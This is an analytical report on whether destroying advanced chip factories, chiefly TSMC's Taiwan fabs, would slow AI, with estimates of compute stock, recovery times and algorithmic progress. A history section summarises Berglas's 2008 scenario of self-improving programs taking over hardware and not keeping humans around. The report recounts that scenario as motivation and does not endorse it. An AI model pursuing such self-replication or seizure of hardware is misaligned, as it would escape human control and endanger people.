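# Would Destroying Advanced Chip Factories Slow AI? Effects on Computing Power, GPU Prices and Investment

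## Advanced chip factories and the idea of destroying them to slow AI

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, nearly all of which are made in a small number of factories, most of them in Taiwan. People who worry about where AI is heading have sometimes asked whether AI would slow down if a government destroyed those factories, and for how long. The answer depends on how many chips already exist, how fast new ones arrive, how soon someone could rebuild the factories, and whether anyone would pay to do so.

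A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest by a wide margin is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Leading-edge chips come from the newest and densest processes in volume production, which have names such as 3nm and 2nm. A GPU is strictly a graphics processor, but most developers use GPUs to train and run AI models, and people often use the word loosely to include rival AI chips such as Google's TPUs. Compute means the computing power available for AI. Analysts measure it in operations per second or in multiples of a standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100.

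### How an AI chip comes to exist

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips, have no leading-edge fabs. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and send the design to a foundry. Designing a chip takes a long time, even for chips that now look simple. Intel's Pentium 4, released in 2000 with 42 million transistors, took hundreds of engineers five years to design.

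The foundry then builds the design on wafers about the size of a dinner plate. Machines project a pattern of light onto a coated wafer, etch the pattern into the surface and add new material, repeating the cycle layer by layer for weeks. A single mistake can make a chip worthless, so the industry tracks yield, the share of chips from a wafer that work. Finally, the foundry cuts the wafer into logic dies, which do the computing.

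A logic die needs a lot of fast memory close to it. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory dies stacked on top of one another. HBM comes from different companies and factories than the logic dies do: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that by the end of 2025 HBM made up 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components, and logic dies only 13–14%.

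The next step is advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one working chip. TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC's customers cannot simply go elsewhere because conventional packaging does not allow enough connections between the parts. A logic die leaves fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about 8 weeks before. The chips are then installed in servers, which go into data centres. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025.

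These steps have not limited AI equally. In 2025 the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest. The fabs that make logic dies therefore did not limit AI chip production in 2025, and if some were destroyed, AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining capacity. That slack is shrinking, though. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3nm process, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

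Destroying advanced chip factories would cut the annual flow of AI chips (those newly produced in a year) but leave the installed stock (all those in use at a given time) running. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold to date at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the total sold by the start of that year.

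### Who makes leading-edge chips, and where

TSMC makes around 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to estimates by Epoch AI and *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. Most of that production is in Taiwan. TSMC also has a site in Arizona, which the first Trump administration encouraged it to open.

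Published market shares usually cover foundry revenue from both old and new manufacturing processes, so they understate TSMC's position in the chips that AI uses. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, with Samsung at 6% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, at 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives similar figures for the second quarter: 72.5% for TSMC, 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC. Neither list includes Intel, which mostly makes chips of its own design.

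TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, but Intel in the United States and Samsung in South Korea now have the technology too. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both companies brought 2nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. TSMC followed within months, and by the third quarter its growing 2nm output was helping to raise its market share. Samsung's weakness is yield, and Counterpoint Research calls improving it on the 2nm process the key to winning advanced orders.

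SMIC makes phone processors and AI server chips for Huawei, among other customers. Counterpoint Research attributes SMIC's record revenue to strong demand inside China and to orders moving over from abroad. SMIC is small compared with TSMC, but it is the only sizeable source of AI chips under the Chinese government's control, and a strike on Taiwan would leave it intact.

### Why so few companies make them

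The first reason is money. Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, observed that the cost of chip-making tools doubles about every four years, which is now known as Rock's law, or Moore's second law. (Moore's first law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, since updated), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, has the fullest collection of fab costs in the literature on slowing AI. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017 the chief executive of GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, estimated that a 7nm fab would cost $10–12 billion and a 5nm one $14–18 billion.

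Rock's law has a patchy record. Doubling every four years from 1998 would have brought the cost of a fab to $12 billion by 2010, more than twice the actual figure. Critics had noticed the gap by 2003, when the market research firm VLSI Research put the price of a fab at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Fabs had instead become more productive, with machines that handled about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s and 40 to 50 a decade later. The critics added that the price of a fab matters less than the value of its output, so a $100 billion fab would be a bargain if its transistors were cheap enough. After 2010, costs rose roughly as the law predicts. The increase from $5 billion to the 2017 estimate for a 5nm fab implies a doubling about every four years, although this rate is approximate because the fabs compared differ in size.

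Whatever the rate, fewer companies now make the most advanced chips. Branwen reproduces a 2012 count that found 20 manufacturers at 130nm, an old process by then, and 5 at 22/20nm. At 2nm there are three. Cheap labour offers newcomers little help, since a 2005 study that Branwen quotes found that wages were less than 10% of costs in the newest American fabs of the time. A company must sell enough chips to keep a very expensive factory full, and the market can support only a few companies with sales that large.

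The second reason is learning by doing. In many industries, each time a company doubles the total number of units it has made, the cost of the next unit falls by a roughly constant percentage. Engineers call this an experience curve, and Branwen cites a 2013 study that found one in nearly all of about 60 technologies. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling, a company that had made a thousand times as many units as its rival would be about ten doublings ahead, and its unit cost would be about a ninth of the rival's.

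Branwen's best illustration comes from the 1940s, when the engineers of an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had to choose between cheap mass-market vacuum tubes and premium ones sold for long life. The premium tubes were often less reliable because their makers had produced fewer of them. More than half of the machine's 3,474 tubes ended up being one ordinary type, the 6J6.

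In chipmaking, the same effect shows up in yield. A competitor can buy the machines TSMC uses and still throw away a large share of its wafers until its engineers have run enough of them to learn what goes wrong. Some of that knowledge is unwritten and held by particular teams, which is one reason to doubt that money alone could replace a lost fab quickly.

### Where the idea came from

Proposals to slow AI through its hardware are older than the current AI boom. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Berglas (2008) argued that a computer about as good at programming as people are could improve a copy of itself, and that the copy could do the same, until the machines were far more capable than their makers. Natural selection among such programs would favour those that were good at surviving and taking over hardware, and Berglas saw no reason why they would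 keep humans around. He thought software was impossible to police, since a small team anywhere might write the decisive program, but that chip making was easier to control because it needs big investments, rare machinery and many kinds of specialist.

So he proposed a moratorium on faster computers: "Just make it illegal to build the chips." He modeled it on nuclear fuel controls, under which governments restrict plutonium and enriched uranium because the bomb itself is comparatively easy to make. He hoped to gain a few decades, perhaps centuries.

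Berglas thought computers were already almost powerful enough to run an artificial intelligence and that the missing piece was software. If that was right, a freeze on new chips would come too late, and he went further by calling for weaker new processors and the destruction of existing ones. He later abandoned the idea. Branwen records that Berglas no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively or prevent the creation of human-level AI.

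Branwen had reached the subject independently and asked a narrower question. Suppose somebody had already made the case for slowing computing down. Could it be done? The essay runs through four claims:

1. Changes in Moore's law affect which kinds of software people can create, AI included.
2. The semiconductor industry is physically very centralised.
3. States could put these centralised facilities out of action, while terrorists and other small groups could not.
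4. It follows that whoever can act on the facilities can steer Moore's law.

The first claim had a different purpose in 2012. Branwen was comparing two routes to machine intelligence. Brain emulation, which simulates a human brain in enough detail to think, would take huge amounts of computing power. AI written from scratch might need much less if programmers found clever enough methods. Slower chips would hold back emulation more, so on Branwen's reasoning a government might restrict fabs to let AI written from scratch arrive first. But the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and AI written from scratch now depends on chip production far more than the essay assumed. The first claim is therefore stronger today, but it now suggests that restricting fabs would slow this kind of AI rather than help it arrive before emulation.

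The second claim has held up well. Branwen compared the industry to a bow tie, with many suppliers on one side, many uses on the other and a handful of fabs as the knot. Some might object that pressure on large fabs would merely scatter production among small ones. Branwen replied that chips are cheap because they are made at scale, so small fabs would produce expensive chips and the higher costs would still cause a slowdown. If every fab were gone but research continued, engineers would still know how to make better processors but could make them only in tiny, expensive batches. Branwen also cited the disk-drive shortage after the 2011 floods in Thailand as evidence that losing factories can set an industry back for years.

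The argument is weakest in the step from the third claim to the fourth. Branwen mainly had in mind regulation by a world authority. The options ranged from withdrawing subsidies to, at the extreme, using force, but Branwen was almost certain that no state would bomb fabs to delay AI. In 2012 the leading fabs were also all in the United States or in countries friendly to it. Branwen already thought China was unlikely to join any Western scheme to restrict chips, and Chinese AI chips now exist.

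When Branwen first posted the essay on an online forum, many readers missed its restraint. Some took it for advocacy of terrorism, and one regular appears to have left the site over it. Branwen changed the title, rewrote the opening and stated near the top that terrorists could not cause such a slowdown. The current version has a section on why terrorism would fail and why anyone seriously worried about AI would be foolish to try it.

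A decade later, in 2022, a reader commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum post about Taiwan's chip industry asked whether striking fabs would make much difference, given all the chips already in the world. The essay had largely passed over this question. The reader reasoned that if computing power doubled every 18 months, then 18 months of production would equal everything made before it, which seemed too extreme to believe. The reply discussed the industry's dependence on Taiwan but did not address this point.

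When output of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all the AI chips ever made. A halt in production would leave every existing chip working, but it would end the growth that has lately more than doubled the total each year.

### Preventive and preemptive strikes

Attacking chip factories to slow AI would usually be a preventive strike, although people often call it preemptive. A preventive strike aims to stop a threat that may arise later, while a preemptive strike responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent, such as when enemy forces are massing at the border. The difference matters legally because many international lawyers accept some right to act against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept a right to act against a danger that is still years away.

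A strike on fabs to slow AI would almost always be preventive, because the supply chain is slow. The logic dies in a fab today are about four months from shipping as finished chips. Someone then has to install the chips, and a developer has to train a model on them. If a rival were about to use a dangerous AI system, that system would be running on chips that had left the factory long before, so destroying the fab would not affect it.

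The best-known proposals to destroy Taiwan's fabs have little to do with AI risk. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's quarterly suggested that the United States and Taiwan threaten to wreck TSMC's facilities to deter a Chinese invasion. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later argued for destroying the fabs rather than letting China have them, and compared this to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany. Both proposals envisaged destroying the fabs after a war had begun, to deny them to China. They are preventive only in the sense that the feared harm, a Chinese military equipped with the world's best chips, lay some years in the future. A Council on Foreign Relations article rejects both proposals. Its main objection to the deterrent is that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had any fabs and would want it just as much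 without them.

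## How far the supply of AI chips would fall, and for how long

A strike would stop the production of new chips but spare existing ones, so the size of the loss depends on how the installed stock compares with a year's production. The two are nearly equal because production has grown so fast.

### The basic calculation

If growth is steady, the nine-month doubling time that Epoch AI found for newly sold computing power is enough to work out the relative size of the stock. Call the current flow F, measured in H100-equivalents a year. Anything that doubles every 0.75 years grows at a continuous rate of

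r = ln 2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.92 a year.

The flow t years ago was F × e^(−rt), and adding up all past flows gives a stock of

S = F ÷ r ≈ 1.08 × F.

All the AI chips in the world therefore amount to about 1.1 years of production at the current rate, so another year at that rate would add 92% to the stock.

Suppose that a tenth of production survives a strike and that output then stays constant. The surviving factories add a tenth of 92%, or about 9%, of the original stock each year. The table gives the installed stock as a multiple of its size on the day of the strike, for several shares of surviving production.

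| Share of AI chip production that survives | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 30% | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.83 |
| 80% | 1.74 | 2.48 | 3.22 |
| No strike, growth continues | 2.5 | 6.4 | 16 |

If a tenth of chip production survived, AI companies would have 28% more computing power three years after the strike than on the day it happened, but 92% less than they would have had without it. The strike would not help a government that feared what developers could do with today's chips, but it could hold back systems that need many times today's computing power for as long as the fabs stayed shut down.

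The ratio of 1.1 is reasonably consistent with sales data. Epoch AI also found that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth that the formula implies. In an older Epoch AI table of quarterly sales, the entries through the third quarter of 2024 add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.9 years of production at that quarter's rate. The ratio was lower then partly because quarterly sales had grown about sixfold in 2023 and partly because the table includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips only from 2024.

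The bottom row of the table is the least certain because it extends a recent trend that might not last three more years, even in peacetime. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the improvement in energy efficiency at about 40% a year, so sixteen times the computing power in three years would need nearly six times the electricity. Growth may also have been slowing since 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. But the conclusion holds even without rapid growth. If production had stayed flat at today's rate, the stock would still have reached 3.8 times its present size after three years, about three times what it would reach if only a tenth of production survived.

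### Chips in the pipeline, wear and spare capacity

The calculation assumes the strike would cut deliveries at once, leaving out the 16 weeks between fab and shipment. If the finished dies, the packaging plants and the memory supply all survived, deliveries would continue as normal for those 16 weeks and the stock would grow by a third, more than the surviving tenth of production would add in three years. The table would in effect start 16 weeks late, and the stock after three years would be 1.66 times its original size instead of 1.28.

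If the packaging plants were also destroyed, only chips that had already been packaged would ship. These would add about eight weeks' deliveries, or 15% of a year's. Nvidia and AMD also hold inventories of parts and finished chips, which would slightly reduce the shortfall further in the first months.

Wear would reduce the number of working chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips as companies deliver them and does not subtract those that owners later retire. It notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial. If a tenth of production survived, new chips could replace only about 9% of the stock a year, so the stock would shrink if chips failed faster than that.

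The stock of working AI chips probably would not shrink much for the first few years, because most of the chips are young. Under steady growth, only 40% of the stock is more than a year old, 16% more than two years old and 6% more than three. In the extreme case where every chip failed at exactly five years old, and a tenth of production survived, the stock would be 1.12 times its original size after three years and 0.97 times after four. It would then drop to 0.46 times in the fifth year, as the large batch of chips made just before the strike wore out. Real failures would be more spread out, but losses would still be small at first and large later, so only a very long outage would reduce the stock much.

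Epoch AI has also measured how long chips are used to train frontier models, which are among the most capable of their day. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. These times reflect obsolescence, because developers move on when newer chips do more computation per dollar and per watt. After a strike there would be few newer chips to move to, so developers would presumably keep training on old ones for as long as the hardware worked.

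The most important assumption is that AI's share of the surviving output stays the same. It would probably rise, since AI companies could outbid phone makers. Epoch AI estimates the world's 2025 supply of 3–5nm wafers, the kind used for that year's AI chips, at 3.2 to 3.5 million. The four big American designers used about 12% of these, or about 400,000. If a tenth of that capacity survived and AI companies bought all of its output, they would have about 330,000 wafers, only about a fifth fewer than the four designers used in 2025.

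This cushion has since shrunk. Live in the Future, a technology site, cites TrendForce figures that put AI's share of TSMC's 3nm capacity at 36% in 2026, up from 5% in 2025. If AI uses 36% of the wafers and only a tenth of capacity survived, that tenth could supply at most 28% of what AI uses now, even if none of it went to phones. The 36% applies only to 3nm, so the share across all advanced processes may well be lower. The surviving factories would also have to be able to make the right designs, and the dies would still need packaging.

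The surviving factories could also make better chips. Performance per AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, partly through better chip layouts and simpler arithmetic, which do not always require a new manufacturing process. If chips from the surviving tenth kept improving at that pace, with no increase in wafer output, the stock of computing power would be 1.6 times its original size after three years.

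The loss is larger when measured by capacity to run AI agents. H100-equivalents count only arithmetic operations, but agents also depend on memory and on communication between chips, which have improved faster than arithmetic speed in newer hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity had kept growing at that rate, a strike that cut chip production to a tenth would leave companies after one year with a quarter of the agent capacity they would otherwise have had, compared with 43% of the raw computing power.

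### If only Taiwan's fabs were gone

Losing Taiwan would remove most of the world's leading-edge chip production. TSMC's Arizona site, Intel's and Samsung's fabs, the Chinese foundry SMIC, and the memory makers in South Korea and the United States would remain. Together they have considerable capacity, but much of it could not immediately make finished AI chips.

Arizona comes closest. TSMC's first fab there has run in high volume since late 2024 on N4, a 4nm-class process, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process of the same class. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that TSMC had made the first GB300s, a Blackwell product, in Arizona that year but had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging.

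That dependence has not ended. TSMC started early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and has not announced which chips the plant will handle or when. In June, Chen (2026) reported in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that TSMC had also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging in the state. The effect of a Taiwan-only strike therefore depends on whether the island's packaging plants survive, along with the power, ports and staff they need. If they do, Arizona's dies could still become AI chips. Otherwise, almost nobody could assemble the dies Arizona produced until new packaging lines opened elsewhere.

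Samsung and Intel have working 2nm processes, but a chip designed for TSMC's process must be redesigned before they can make it. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip on a new process, then another one to two to qualify it and reach high volume (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*). Wei has an interest in telling customers that leaving TSMC is slow, and desperate designers might accept a cruder chip to save time. But even half of his three-year minimum would leave a gap of a year and a half.

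SMIC would keep making chips for Huawei, whose manufacturing chain is separate from TSMC's. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Its share of computing power was probably smaller, since Epoch AI rates the Ascend 910C at about three-quarters of an H100 and Nvidia's current chips are much faster than the H100. If Huawei were the only remaining supplier of AI chips, the world's stock would grow by 5% a year or less.

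China would still start far behind. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China also relies on TSMC for smuggled chips, and a strike would cut off that supply too. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power in the country. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay on how a war would affect AI forecasts, suggests for this reason that the United States might keep much of its lead, but presents this as uncertain and calls for proper modelling of how fast each side could expand production.

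### If every leading-edge fab were gone

Destroying all the leading-edge fabs, including TSMC's in Arizona and those of Samsung and Intel, would end production of top AI chips once those already in the pipeline were finished. Older fabs would survive, as would the memory makers, the chip designers and the firms that build chip-making machines. Whether SMIC's fabs survived would depend on how "leading-edge" was defined, because their processes lag behind the most advanced ones but still produce AI chips.

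Older fabs can make AI chips, but worse ones. Based on Nvidia's price records, its H100 of 2022 did 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016. Some of that gain came from better layouts and lower-precision arithmetic, which designers could carry over to an older process, so a return to 2016 factories would not erase all of it. Yadav and Reason, in a report on Taiwan's chip industry for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, reach a similar range by a different method. They estimate that training a leading model on chips made with older processes would cost less than 10 to 20 times as much as on chips made with the newest ones.

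A penalty of that size would make the rapid growth of the past few years unaffordable, though some large projects could still go ahead. The chips would also use more power for the same work, and data centres are already short of electricity. The chips already installed would be by far the best hardware anyone had, so their owners would have every reason to repair them and keep them running.

Losing every advanced chip factory would differ from losing Taiwan alone mainly in how hard it would be to recover. If Samsung, Intel and the Arizona factories were still running, engineers could train new staff and test new designs on working production lines. With every line gone, they would have to restart an extremely difficult manufacturing process from documents and memory, while several companies competed for the same few machines.

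### What rebuilding involves

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in 2026 that building a new fab takes two to three years, with "no shortcuts", and that ramping up production takes another one to two, for a total of three to five years. He was answering questions about Elon Musk's plan to build a chip factory that could compete with TSMC, according to the industry site SemiWiki, which quotes the exchange. TSMC's own record in Arizona fits his estimate. The company chose the site in 2020 and reached high-volume production in late 2024.

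TSMC's second Arizona fab should take about a year to go from installing equipment to volume production. TSMC finished the building in 2025. In July 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would be moved in during the fourth quarter of that year. By October, TSMC was installing machines and had brought forward its target for volume production to the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang), a Chinese-language account of the company's earnings call. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) gives a similar lag of up to a year, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

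The fastest new capacity after a strike would therefore come from buildings that were already standing or nearly finished. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed tomorrow, the second Arizona fab could still start making 3nm chips in 2027, provided its machines had arrived and its engineers could get there. TSMC's second Japanese fab is due to make 3nm chips in 2028, according to *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, a newsletter report on the April 2026 results. The third Arizona fab should start receiving equipment in September 2027 and reach volume production by the end of the decade.

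These plants would replace only part of what Taiwan makes. TSMC plans 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, the state will have around 30% of TSMC's 2nm and more advanced capacity once the fabs announced by then are complete. TSMC has since announced more, including several in Arizona in July 2026, but in December it was only breaking ground on the fifth.

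**Lithography machines.** Leading-edge fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Yadav and Reason cite a 2022 estimate that TSMC owned half of ASML's machines. If a strike destroyed those, ASML would have to replace them while its other customers were also trying to expand. At its mid-2020s pace of roughly 50 EUV machines a year, replacing every hundred lost machines would take its entire output for two years.

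ASML could build more machines, but it relies on specialist suppliers and could not expand production quickly. It could also send new machines first to the factories that make AI chips. Because AI needs only a fraction of the world's advanced wafers, giving it priority would restore the supply of AI chips long before phones and laptops returned to their old volumes.

Low yields would make the shortage of machines worse. If half as many chips on each wafer work, the factory needs twice as many wafers and twice the machine time for the same output. Most of the teams that know how to raise yields are in Taiwan. Yadav and Reason also stress that ASML's machines need constant attention from skilled technicians.

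The speed of the recovery would depend heavily on what happened to TSMC's engineers. If the fabs were gone but the engineers were alive and free to travel, TSMC could send them to Arizona and Japan, and rival companies would compete to hire them. If a war trapped or killed them, staff at the new fabs would have to relearn much of what those engineers knew from experience. According to the essay on Taiwan war timelines, a small number of people reportedly hold a good part of TSMC's critical knowledge. Losing them would be a severe setback, but a group that small would also be easier to move abroad.

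New packaging lines could probably open sooner than new fabs. According to Epoch AI, TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC did this with its own experienced staff, so that pace is what is possible under good conditions. Packaging could still delay the first chips after a strike on Taiwan alone, because TSMC has a working fab in Arizona but no packaging plant there.

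### Why estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of the recovery time differ by a factor of nine, but they do not all describe the same recovery. The shortest is 20 months, which the essay on Taiwan war timelines gives as the time other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. The essay cites a linked report for the figure without explaining the calculation.

The longest estimate comes from a 2022 online post about Taiwan's chip industry, which predicted that world production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. A technology policy director at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, was interviewed for the post. He thought that replacement fabs would take at least a few years to build and that, without Taiwan's engineers, the industry would end up "a decade behind, at least". Wei's figures for an ordinary new fab fall in between.

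| Estimate | What would recover | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Rivals' technology catches up with TSMC's | Rivals' fabs are still running |
| 3–5 years | One new fab reaches high volume | An experienced company has its staff and suppliers |
| A decade or more | Factories elsewhere match TSMC's skill | Taiwan's engineers are unavailable |
| About 15 years | World chip output returns to normal | Taiwan's whole chip industry is gone, suppliers included |

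Matching TSMC's technology is much easier than replacing its capacity. A rival can match TSMC's best process on a few thousand wafers and still be years from making as many chips. Samsung's and Intel's 2nm devices have arguably caught up already, yet TSMC still makes most of the world's advanced chips. The 20-month figure is therefore a poor guide to when AI companies would get their supply back.

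The 15-year figure has the opposite problem. It covers every kind of chip, and the post offers no calculation to support it, only the argument that new fabs, tools and know-how would take a very long time to acquire. According to the post, Taiwan makes over half of the world's chips, so nearly half of current production would survive. Total output could fall to early-2000s levels only if factories elsewhere also stopped. The author argued in the comments that Samsung and Intel depend on Taiwanese inputs that would take years to replace. A war that ruined Taiwan's whole economy might cut off those inputs, but the loss of the fabs alone would not.

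The policy director's estimate of a decade deserves more weight because it has a clear basis, which is that new staff need years to reach good yields. But he was describing the worst case, and more of the necessary skill exists outside Taiwan now than when he spoke. At that time, TSMC had no fab running in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel were not yet selling 2nm chips.

Three to five years seems the most reasonable estimate for the supply of AI chips to recover if only Taiwan's fabs were lost and most of the engineers survived. AI chips needed only about 400,000 wafers in 2025, so their makers would not have to wait for the whole industry to recover. They could take over existing production lines, and would get priority on new ones if they paid the most. Fabs in Arizona could restore some supply sooner, once packaging was available there. If every leading-edge fab were lost, recovery would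 almost certainly take more than five years and could plausibly take a decade, though there is no comparable precedent to base an estimate on.

Under the stock-and-flow formula, if production took four years to return to its old level and then resumed doubling every nine months, the installed stock of computing power would remain about four years behind where it would otherwise have been. Faster growth after the rebuilding could close some of that gap. AI itself would fall behind by less than four years, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the chips they had. This schedule assumes that someone would pay for the new factories.

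## How much AI progress would slow

If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing for three years but researchers kept improving their methods at the usual speed, AI progress would be delayed by about one year, according to a rough calculation. If the shortage also halved the speed of those improvements, the delay would be about two years. How much the shortage would slow research depends on how heavily new methods rely on experiments, which also need chips.

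### What AI companies do with their chips

AI companies use compute in three ways. Training produces a finished model by adjusting its internal numbers using a huge amount of data. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test ideas for the next model, such as a new design or a different mix of data. Serving means running finished models for customers and the company's own staff.

Companies have rarely published how they divide their chips among these uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measurements that the public should be able to follow, including this division. Dean and Larsen (2026) give two hypothetical examples of such a disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In the first, a company racing ahead uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable. In the second, a company that has agreed to slow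 down uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers.

After a strike, a company could turn customers away and give its researchers the chips that had served them. The company in the first example could raise its research compute by half at most, which would replace about five months of the hardware growth it had lost. The company in the second example could triple its research compute by raising research's share of its total compute from 20% to 60%, which would replace about 14 months of lost growth. Either company could do this only once and would give up sales that help pay for the research.

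Training the finished model takes less compute than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest models may have used more, as a commenter pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

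An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents could do 10²⁶ operations in about three days. The world had more than 15 million of them at the start of 2026. Destroying the fabs would not stop anyone from training more models like these, and a company could make its final training runs ten times larger if it accepted fewer experiments. backslashN called Kaplan's figure bad news for proposals to slow AI by controlling compute, because dangerous models might soon need too little hardware for inspectors to notice.

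### Where recent progress came from

Ho and colleagues, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, have made one of the most useful estimates of how much AI gains from better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

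C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Models in the same generation used the same methods, so the comparison isolated the effect of compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

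The sixfold figure is rough. The three Llama generations gave very different values of k, and the range for the annual gain runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The paper also gives the result in units of capability. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, they would still have improved by about 0.3 units a year.

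Kaplan gives algorithms even more of the credit, writing that they have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if Anthropic got most of its gains from better methods but needed many chips to find them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not get much larger.

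"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates includes better training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year, far below six a year. But their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and left out everything companies keep secret or do after the first stage of training.

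### A three-year freeze, worked through

The calculation multiplies the amount of hardware by the efficiency of the methods to get what researchers call effective compute. In a normal year, hardware grows 2.5-fold and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If hardware stops growing, effective compute grows only sixfold.

Over three frozen years, effective compute would grow by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 times. Two normal years would bring 15 × 15, or 225 times. Three frozen years are therefore worth almost exactly two normal ones, and AI ends up about a year behind. In general,

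delay = T × ln h ÷ (ln h + ln a),

where T is the length of the freeze in years, h is the normal yearly growth in hardware and a is the yearly gain in efficiency. With these inputs, each frozen year costs about four months. If a tenth of chip production survived the strike, the extra chips would shorten the three-year delay by only about a month.

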